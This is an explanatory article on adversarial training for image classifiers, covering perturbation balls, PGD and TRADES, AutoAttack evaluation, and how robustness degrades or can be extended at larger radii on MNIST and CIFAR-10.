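# Large neighbourhoods and small perturbation balls in robust neural network training

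## Adversarial training and the perturbation ball

Adversarial training trains neural networks so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. With ordinary training, a classifier can be accurate on natural photographs, yet someone with access to it can alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and cause the classifier to mislabel it, often with high confidence. The altered copy is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates these examples throughout training and trains the network to give them the correct labels.

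Adversarial training needs a rule for which changes an attacker may make, since an attacker free to change anything could replace the image with a picture of something else. The rule is almost always that the network must give the original label to every input within a fixed distance, called the radius, of each training example. The radii in common use are small, which raises the questions of how a network trained at such a radius behaves on inputs outside it, and what goes wrong if the radius is increased.

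### Measuring a perturbation

An input x is a list of d numbers, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights. The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Training changes θ to lower the average loss, while an attacker changes x to raise the loss with θ fixed.

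Papers in this literature often use two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, at 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Researchers usually scale every value to lie between 0 and 1. Since image files store each value as one of 256 levels, a change of 8/255 is eight levels, or about 3% of the range.

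For a perturbation δ, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ball of radius ε around x contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. In the ℓ∞ norm this "ball" is really a cube with sides of length 2ε, and in the ℓ2 norm it is round. The two norms are related by

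$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty,$$

and the right-hand side becomes an equality when every value changes by the same amount. So a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has Euclidean length √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The customary ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which puts the corners of the ℓ∞ cube more than three times too far away to fall inside the ℓ2 ball. But an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can also go entirely into one colour value, which then moves by half its range, about sixteen times what the cube allows. Neither region contains the other, and a radius quoted without its norm tells the reader very little.

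### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work starts from. Where ordinary training minimises the expected loss on the examples themselves, their objective minimises the expected loss at the worst point near each example:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(\theta, x', y) \right].$$

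The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. This formulation is attractive because the objective does not refer to any particular attack. If the loss is small at the worst point of a ball, it is small at every point in it, so no attack confined to the ball can succeed.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss when an attacker uses it. For an ℓ∞ ball, one round of training goes as follows.

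1. Start from a random point x⁰ inside the ball around the training example x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point. Keep only the sign of each component, and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back onto the ball: if a value has moved more than ε from its original, reset it to the nearest permitted value. (A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 1.)
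4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. The last point is the adversarial example.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss at that adversarial example with respect to the weights, and move the weights so as to lower the loss. Then take the next batch of examples and begin again.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

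where Π stands for the projection. Take a colour value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a radius of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, and there it stays. For an ℓ2 ball the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 within a radius of 8 on CIFAR-10, and forty steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 0.3 on MNIST. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so their CIFAR-10 training takes roughly eight times as much computation as normal training.

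The evidence that such a short search can stand in for the true maximum is experimental. For five images from each collection, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball. The searches ended at many points far apart from one another, but the losses there were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network able to resist PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. The support for step 5 is also experimental. Danskin's theorem says that the gradient at an exact maximiser gives a direction that lowers the whole objective, provided the loss is continuously differentiable. Common networks do not meet that condition and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so the argument for step 5 is that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training. It does not fall for every network, and small ones trained against PGD sometimes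 ended up predicting the same class for every image.

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, combines the ordinary loss on the unaltered image with a penalty on the largest change in the network's output within the ball around that image. The weight on the penalty controls the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and stability within the ball.

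### Robust accuracy, certified accuracy and weak attacks

Researchers would like to know the share of test inputs that a trained network labels correctly at every point in the ball. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard, so in practice they bound it from above and below. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes these bounds in terms of the loss. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss in the ball because it finds one bad point and there may be worse ones, while a verification method gives an upper bound because it over-estimates the range of outputs the network could produce in the ball.

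For accuracy, the order reverses. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a stated attack failed, so it is an upper bound on the share classified correctly over the whole ball. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only the inputs for which someone has proved this. If an attack breaks 500 of 1,000 test images and a verifier proves 300 safe, the true figure is between 30% and 50%, and 200 images are undecided. Adversarial training tends to leave many images undecided because, as Melis and colleagues note, it produces networks that are hard to verify.

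Robust accuracy can overstate a network's robustness because it counts a failed attack as a success for the defender even when the ball contains an adversarial example that the search missed. In the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiments, the same trained network scored 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

The gap can be far larger when the training attack is weak. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full length ε, and people keep trying to train with it because it needs little compute. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 4/255, the FGSM-trained network kept 61.58% accuracy under a strong attack. At 8/255, it classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. The network had learned to classify the particular points that one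 step produces, but it still misclassified points elsewhere in the same ball.

The strong attack in that experiment was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They built it so that a defence could no longer appear robust because its developers had tuned the attack badly. It runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the network's decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences, and all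 but one scored lower than originally claimed, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30.

Testing with four attacks can expose weaknesses that a single attack misses. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested a face classifier, trained with a privacy defence, at a radius of 0.031. The classifier kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack alone, but only 0.9% under each of the two PGD versions and zero under the ensemble.

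Because AutoAttack is itself an attack, a score under it is still an upper estimate of robustness. *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard that adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, therefore also invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed against individual defences, in case new defences adapt to AutoAttack.

### The customary radii, and where results stand

The ℓ∞ radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 became customary through the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, who published their code and invited others to attack the networks. They justified using a ball by arguing that the permitted changes should capture perceptual similarity, so that the altered image still looks like the original. They called the ℓ∞ ball a natural notion that others had already studied, and said that better notions of similarity were an important direction for later work. They used the two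 radii as experimental settings and did not derive them from a measurement.

The conventional perturbation budgets have remained in use. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls 8/255 the standard budget, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still uses it for its benchmark runs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that many studies test only at this radius, and itself tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Using a fixed radius makes a decade of results comparable, but it also means that much less is known about other radii.

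*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines all 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at 8/255. The best has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images ("clean" accuracy). It comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took the previous record holder, which had 73.71% robust accuracy, and modified it after training to block small fluctuations in its internal features. The table lists it alongside earlier results from the leaderboard's late-2020 edition.

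| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (tested at 0.031, about 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Progress has been real but slow, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The 98 models average only 53.44%. Even the record holder fails on about a quarter of test images when each colour value can change by 3%, and its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the best ordinarily trained network's. Anyone training for a larger radius therefore starts from a problem that is still unsolved at the small one.

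### Three distances

How far robustness could extend, even in principle, depends on three distances that are easy to run together.

The training radius ε is a choice. The trainer picks it, usually once for the whole dataset.

The data limit ε to half the distance between an example and the nearest input of another class. If two examples with different labels are a distance s apart, the balls around them meet when ε reaches s/2, and the objective then assigns two labels to the same point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, define this limit for whole classes instead of single examples. They model each class as a surface in the input space and take the set of points equally close to two surfaces. The distance from the data to that set bounds the radius at which a classifier can be correct throughout every ball. For example, the bound is one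 for two flat sheets two units apart.

The distance over which the true label holds depends on what the image shows. A handwritten 7 stops being a 7 at some point as its strokes are erased, and no other digit in the dataset needs to be near that point. The true label can therefore stop applying well before the nearest input of another class. In the ℓ∞ norm, every image has a hard limit, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues point out. They were responding to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, which no classifier could achieve against a competent attack. The MNIST radius of 0.3 is more than half of that limit. The distance also varies with direction, since lightening the background changes a digit less than an equally large change that removes a stroke, but a ball permits the same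 amount of change in both directions.

Suppose a network trained at some safe radius gives the correct label throughout the ball around every training example. Every attack inside those balls then fails, but this does not determine how the network labels points just outside them. Two networks can agree on all the balls, each with almost no adversarial loss on the training set, and disagree everywhere else.

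Attackers also don't have to start from a training example. A new photograph falls inside a ball of radius 8/255 only if it matches some training image to within 3% at each of 3,072 values, and few will. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore let the attacker start from any natural input. A robust network must then classify correctly throughout a tube around these inputs, and the balls around a finite training set cover only part of it. They propose replacing the balls with Voronoi cells, each containing the points closer to one training example than to any other.

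The scores in the table show some robustness outside the training balls, because they come from test images that the networks never saw, though at the same radius as in training. The guarantee on the training balls cannot explain this robustness, so it must depend on how networks happen to behave between and beyond their training examples. Only experiments at other radii can show how far out that behaviour lasts.

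## Training at one radius and testing at another

The most direct test of how far robustness extends is to train a network at one radius and attack it at a larger one. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) did this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, using a 200-step PGD attack on networks trained at the usual radii. An MNIST network trained at 0.3 correctly classified 98% of unaltered digits, 91% under attack at 0.3, and only 15% at 0.4. A CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 correctly classified 87% of unaltered photographs, 53% under attack at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255.

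A classifier that gives every image the same label is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images at any radius, because no attack can change its answer and the ten classes are equally common. The network trained at 8/255 is eight percentage points more accurate than this at 16/255, but less accurate at 32/255. Its true accuracy may be lower than measured, because PGD is only one attack.

### How accuracy falls with distance

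Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tested an intermediate radius on CIFAR-10 and used a stronger attack, GAMA, which takes 100 gradient steps and gave scores at 8/255 within about half a point of AutoAttack's. Their network, trained with PGD at 8/255, scored 81.1% on unaltered images, 49.0% at 8/255, 30.8% at 12/255 and 15.8% at 16/255.

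The decline is close to linear. Accuracy falls by about 16 points for every 4/255 inside the training radius, by 18 points over the next 4/255 and by 15 over the 4/255 after that, so these measurements show no abrupt change at the training radius. On MNIST, by contrast, the network loses seven points as the radius grows from 0 to 0.3, and then 76 points between 0.3 and 0.4.

These networks date from 2022 or earlier. The RobustBench leaderboard lists stronger ones, but it ranks ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10 only at radius 8/255, so its scores do not show how quickly the newer networks fail as the radius grows.

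An attack looks for the single worst point in a ball. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead estimated what fraction of the ball a network misclassifies. This fraction can be far too small to find by drawing random points and counting errors, so they worked towards it in stages:

1. Draw a batch of random points from the ball. For each one, compute how far the highest score of any other class is above or below the score of the original class.
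2. Keep the points that come closest to an error (the top tenth, say), and note the level that they all reach.
3. Refill the batch with random walks that start from the kept points and may not drop below that level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, at which point the kept points are real errors.

Each round in which a tenth of the points survives multiplies the estimate by one tenth. Webb and colleagues computed estimates down to e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and treated anything smaller as zero.

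They applied this to a small MNIST network during robust training. The training method, from Wong and Kolter, minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that an attack finds. The training radius rose from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and training continued for another 50. On 50 test images, the network was already mostly robust to random changes of 0.1 before this training began, and the training made it more robust at 0.2. At 0.3, its robustness started to decline after about 20 epochs, before the training radius had reached 0.1.

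This result comes from one small network, and it measures the fraction of misclassified volume, not the worst case. A ball with almost no misclassified volume can still contain an adversarial example that an attacker would find easily. The result is still evidence against assuming that training on small balls does no harm at larger radii, because the same training helped at twice its final radius and eventually hurt at three times that radius.

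### What the loss constrains outside the ball

A low adversarial loss does have some consequences just outside the ball. Write z_i for the score of class i, and call m the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Cross-entropy loss equals

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big) \;\ge\; \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge -\log\left(e^{L} - 1\right).$$

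If the loss is at most 0.1 everywhere in the ball of radius ε, the margin is at least m = 2.25 there, including on the surface. If the margin shrinks by at most K per unit of distance beyond the surface, it stays above zero, and the label stays the same, out to a radius of at least ε + m/K.

Adversarial training raises m, but no term in its objective limits K outside the ball. A network can therefore keep a wide margin up to the ball's surface and lose it just outside, without increasing the training loss.

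Shaeiri and colleagues solved two idealised problems exactly, which helps to separate what the data determine from what training leaves undetermined. The first resembles MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1. Each of two classes has a template of zeros and ones, and each pixel of an image matches its class's template with the same probability, above one half. The best robust classifier rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 and chooses the template that matches more of them. Rounding at 0.5 undoes any change smaller than 0.5, so this classifier's error is the same at every ℓ∞ radius below 0.5. At a radius of 0.5, the error jumps to one half, the same as guessing.

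Now suppose a classifier rounds at 0.35 instead. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel to 0.3 and lower an inked one to 0.7, but rounding still recovers the original image. The two classifiers therefore have the same adversarial loss at 0.3, and the training objective favours neither cut-off. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can raise every blank pixel above 0.35, and rounding then turns the whole background into ink. Real networks may not work this way, but the example produces the same kind of collapse between 0.3 and 0.4, on data where rounding at 0.5 would avoid it.

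In the second problem the images of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, and the centres of the two clouds are a distance D apart. Under an ℓ2 attack of radius ε, the error of the best classifier is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2\varepsilon - D}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 4σ, this error is 2.3% without an attack, 15.9% at a radius of σ and 50% at 2σ. Here even the best classifier loses accuracy steadily as the radius grows, until at half the distance between the centres it can only guess. The CIFAR-10 curve looks more like this case, but its shape alone cannot show how much of the decline is unavoidable.

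### Why training stalls at a larger radius

When a network trained at a radius of 0.3 fails at 0.4, training it at 0.4 instead may not help. According to Shaeiri and colleagues, Sharma and Chen observed in 2018 that adversarial training on MNIST at 0.4 or above did no better than guessing. Shaeiri and colleagues found that above about 0.35, the adversarial loss does not fall enough even on the training images. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, random initial weights or attack settings made little difference.

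Training from a random start can fail at a large radius either because no weights give a low loss there or because gradient descent cannot reach them. Shaeiri and colleagues showed that such weights exist at 0.4. They took a network already trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4, and the loss fell. They call this extended adversarial training. It has to start from a robust network, since starting from the weights of an ordinarily trained network did not help.

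Part of the trap is probably that the network learns to give a constant answer. A network that assigns each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth for every input has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. A network with random weights has no features that survive a large perturbation, so moving towards a constant answer is an easy way to lower its adversarial loss. A network trained at 0.3 already has features that survive most of the larger perturbation.

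Shaeiri and colleagues base their own explanation on plots of the loss. They computed the adversarial loss along the straight line in weight space from the initial weights θ₀ to the final weights θ₁, at points (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁ for a between 0 and 1. From a random start, the curve was convex (bowl-shaped) for small radii and lost that shape as the radius grew. From robust weights, it was roughly convex even for the larger radius. The loss at the old radius also stayed low along the whole line, which suggests that the extra training stays among weights that are already robust at 0.3, and would explain why five epochs are enough. But training does not follow this line, and the line covers very little of a high-dimensional space, so the plots are suggestive at most.

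### Starting from a smaller radius

On MNIST, extended training worked very well. The network extended from 0.3 to 0.4 scored 90% at 0.4, where the network trained only at 0.3 had 15%, and it kept its 98% on unaltered digits. On CIFAR-10 the same method had a considerable cost:

| CIFAR-10 training radius | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
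| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Extending training to 16/255 raised accuracy at that radius by 14 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12. The network extended to 32/255 mislabels two thirds of unperturbed photographs, and its accuracy under attack at 32/255 is only six points higher than always giving the same answer would achieve. All these scores come from 200-step PGD. Shaeiri and colleagues ran stronger attacks on their MNIST networks but thought them unnecessary on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at large radii was already low.

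Addepalli and colleagues later repeated the extension to 16/255 with a smaller network and the stronger GAMA attack, and got 72.0% clean accuracy, 49.2% at 8/255 and 23.0% at 16/255. They also trained a network with PGD at 16/255 from random initialization, which reached 64.9%, 46.7% and 26.7% on the same three measures. So a network can learn from random initialization at this radius on CIFAR-10. Starting from a robust network gave better clean accuracy but slightly worse accuracy at 16/255.

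A more gradual version of the same idea raises the radius throughout training. On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues started at zero, added 0.01 each epoch, and recommended stopping when the training loss suddenly jumps. This gave 91% accuracy at radius 0.4, about the same as extended training. On CIFAR-10 they tried linear and exponential schedules, but the networks either overfitted or had poor robust accuracy.

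Addepalli and colleagues did get a schedule to work on CIFAR-10 two years later. They held the radius at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raised it steadily to 16/255 by the last epoch. Compared with otherwise similar training at a fixed radius of 16/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 71.6% to 77.2% and accuracy at 8/255 from 47.6% to 50.5%, but lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 25.9% to 24.9%.

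### An MNIST score that cannot be real

Extended training also seemed to work on MNIST at a radius of 0.5, where the network scored 80% under the attack used in training. Shaeiri and colleagues point out that this should be impossible, since an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey at that radius.

The network gives the grey image a single label, which is correct for only one of the ten digits, so robust accuracy at 0.5 cannot exceed the share of the most common digit in the test set, about 11%. The measured 80% was therefore nearly 70 points too high.

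Stronger attacks closed most of the gap. PGD with 1,000 steps of size 0.01 lowered the score to 30%. Running it for 2,000 steps with the actual gradient, instead of only its signs, lowered the score to between 14% and 20%. These scores are still above the ceiling, so even the strongest attack tested missed adversarial examples that must exist.

The network had learned to make its gradients misleading. The loss changed in sudden jumps near its test images, so an attack with a few large steps searched it poorly. When Shaeiri and colleagues repeated the training with a finer attack, using 200 steps of size 0.005, the final training loss doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 and accuracy under the same attack fell from 80% to 30%. They believe that with an accurate enough search, training at 0.5 would fail altogether, as it should.

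The 90% at radius 0.4 is still an upper estimate, but it is better supported. The same stronger attacks did not lower it, and neither did attacks without gradients or attacks built on other networks. The idealised MNIST problem also gives no reason to expect a ceiling below 0.5.

### Four methods at 8/255 and 16/255

Whether a larger training radius helps depends on how the attacks are made. Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 8/255 and 16/255 with four methods: PGD training and TRADES, both described in the previous section, friendly adversarial training, and TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Friendly adversarial training is PGD training in which the attack stops soon after it fools the network, though it may run longer past that point as training proceeds. Before each update, AWP shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss, so that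 training favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. All robust accuracies are measured with the GAMA attack.

| Method | Training radius | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 30.8% | 15.8% |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 15.2% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.7% | 34.3% | 22.9% |
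| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 20.2% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.9% | 27.1% | 15.9% |

Compared with PGD training at 8/255, training at 16/255 gains 11 points of accuracy under attack at 16/255 but loses 16 points of clean accuracy. It also loses two points under attack at 8/255, because the network classifies fewer images correctly even without an attack. Of the images it does get right, 72% are still classified correctly under attack at 8/255, against 60% for the network trained at that radius. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the lost clean accuracy to perturbations large enough to change what an image shows, which the next section discusses.

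TRADES gets worse at every test radius when the training radius doubles, and at 16/255 it is no better than always giving the same answer. The stricter task cannot fully explain this, because PGD training uses the same balls and improves. One difference is in the training attack, which in PGD training searches for the point where the correct label is least probable, and in TRADES for the point where the network's output changes most. TRADES measures this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities before and after the perturbation. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered image, so a search that starts close to the image has little gradient to follow. The divergence can also be large where the network is more confident of the correct label, and such a point is useless to an attacker.

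Addepalli and colleagues agree that the KL attack is weaker. Using it in their own training method lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 22.7% to 21.2%, which is too small an effect to explain the TRADES result on its own. The effect seems larger in another pair of their networks, both trained with the AWP form of TRADES at a fixed radius of 16/255 and both with 71.6% clean accuracy. The network trained with the KL attack scored 15.9% at 16/255, and the one trained with a cross-entropy attack scored 25.9%. A few other settings also differed, so the ten-point gap is not all due to the attack, but the comparison shows that the TRADES penalty itself can work at this radius.

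The scores against weaker attacks fit this explanation. Addepalli and colleagues also tested each network with a single gradient step from a random start. Of the images on which that attack failed at 16/255, GAMA also failed on 34% after PGD training at 8/255 and on 58% after PGD training at 16/255. For TRADES, the same increase in training radius lowered the share from 40% to 27%, so the network's apparent robustness depended more on the weakness of the attack.

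A simpler way to compare the methods is to hold clean accuracy fixed. When Addepalli and colleagues tuned each existing method to about 80% clean accuracy, the best training radii were between 8/255 and 12/255, and every method's accuracy at 16/255 under GAMA was between about 15% and 20%. Most of PGD training's gain at 16/255 had come from giving up clean accuracy. Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, reached 22.7% at 16/255 with 80.2% clean accuracy.

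### Single steps and catastrophic overfitting

Dependence on a weak attack is most extreme when training uses only one gradient step. The FGSM-trained network in the previous section, for example, had no robust accuracy at 8/255. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, usually within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises and can exceed clean accuracy.

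In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a failed network trained with FGSM at 8/255 and tested it with single steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply for steps of 2/255. For steps in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and dropped at 6/255. The network had fitted examples at the training distance but still made errors closer to the original image. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training steps that are fairly long and always the same length.

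A network that is robust throughout a large ball is also robust in the smaller balls inside it. Training on only one point per ball, near a corner, does not guarantee robustness at smaller radii, and a larger radius leaves more room between that point and the image.

The remedies vary the attack. Earlier methods begin the step from a random point, and one of them, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise and does not clip the result back to the ball. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, also adapts the length of the step to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the start of the step, p the signs of its components, and g′ the gradient at the end of the step. If the loss is roughly quadratic along p, the step length that maximises it is proportional to

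$$\frac{1}{1 - p^{\top} g' / \|g\|_1}.$$

When the gradient has hardly changed, the fraction pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is close to 1, the loss is nearly linear, and SORA takes the longest step allowed. It shortens the step when the gradient has turned, because the loss is then curved. SORA sets the step length for each batch using gradients from earlier batches, which training computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. It then draws a separate step between zero and that length for every colour value.

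SORA starts from a random perturbation of up to one radius, adds a step of up to twice the radius, and clips the result only to the range of valid colours. With a nominal radius of 8/255, a single value can therefore move by as much as 24/255. Training on these points outside the ball is part of how the method avoids failure inside it.

Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA at 8/255 with the same hyperparameters throughout. On PathMNIST, which contains microscope images of colorectal tissue, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.4% for plain FGSM. Its lead over N-FGSM was smaller on ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in 100 classes, at 18.6% to 15.5%. On CIFAR-10, SORA scored 48.6% and N-FGSM 48.7%. The CIFAR-10 scores are probably too high, since they come from PGD with only ten steps, and SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST was about 45.6% under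 that attack, ten points higher than under AutoAttack.

The maximum step length behaves much like a training radius. When Teymourian and colleagues raised it from 1.5 to 2 times the nominal radius on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 45.7% to 48.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.8%. Raising it further to 2.5 times the radius lowered clean accuracy by another four points and increased PGD accuracy by only 0.7 points.

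### Attacks measured in another norm

An attacker can also leave the training ball by distributing the perturbation differently, for instance by changing a few pixels a lot. Even perfect robustness in the ℓ∞ cube of radius 8/255 guarantees robustness only within an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, about a sixteenth of the usual 0.5.

How much further the robustness goes depends on how the network weighs its inputs. Suppose that near an image the margin is a linear function of the input with coefficients w. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower it by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and an ℓ2 attacker with radius r by at most r‖w‖₂. A network that just withstands the first therefore withstands the second up to

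$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}.$$

If w is spread evenly over n values, the ratio is √n. On CIFAR-10, a network that is robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is therefore also robust at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 if it relies evenly on at least 254 of the 3,072 input values. If it relies on only one value, its ℓ∞ robustness implies ℓ2 robustness only up to a radius of 8/255.

In tests, robustness transfers substantially but incompletely to attacks that weren't used in training. Addepalli and colleagues tested a large AWP network that had 56.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its accuracy was 60.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 28.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and 39.1% when the attacker could change seven pixels by any amount. Training on ℓ2 attacks works better against ℓ2 attacks. A smaller network trained that way with the same method had 71.3% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

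A larger ℓ∞ training radius may improve transfer, but the evidence is thin. Addepalli and colleagues used their own method to train a network at radii up to 16/255. At the same clean accuracy, it beat the AWP network on each of these tests, including the one at an ℓ2 radius of 1, where it scored 34.5%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the ℓ2 gains were less than one point. Their method also changes more than the radius, so even the CIFAR-10 gains may have another cause.

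On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues found that the network extended to 0.4 had about 60% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 5, compared with about 30% for the one trained at 0.3. But both figures come from a single 125-step PGD attack, and at 0.5 a score from one PGD attack was off by nearly 70 points.

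## When a large ball contains inputs of another class

If two training examples, a and b, have different labels and are a distance D apart, the balls around them meet once the radius reaches D/2. The midpoint between a and b then lies in both balls and would need both labels.

At radii between D/2 and D, a classifier can still label both examples correctly, but it can be robust at only one of them. At D, each ball contains the other example, and adversarial training can start to reduce ordinary accuracy as well. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) solves this case for a dataset of just these two points, with a share p of the data at a and the rest at b. The attacker can move either example onto the other, so training can present either point with either label. The network minimises its cross-entropy loss by giving a's label probability p everywhere.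 With p = 0.7, it predicts a's label at both points and is wrong on 30% of unaltered data, even though a classifier could label all of that data correctly. Replacing half of each training batch with unaltered examples does not change the result.

### How far apart the classes are

Whether a ball of the usual radius contains inputs of another class depends on the data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest training image with a different label in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from some of ImageNet's classes). The smallest such distance in a dataset is its class separation.

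| Dataset | Class separation | Half of it | Customary radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Every commonly used radius is less than half the separation, although on MNIST the margin is small. Yang and colleagues compared the MNIST separation with a radius of 0.1, which makes the margin look larger. The separation between test images and training images of other classes is slightly greater, at 0.812 on MNIST and 0.220 on CIFAR-10.

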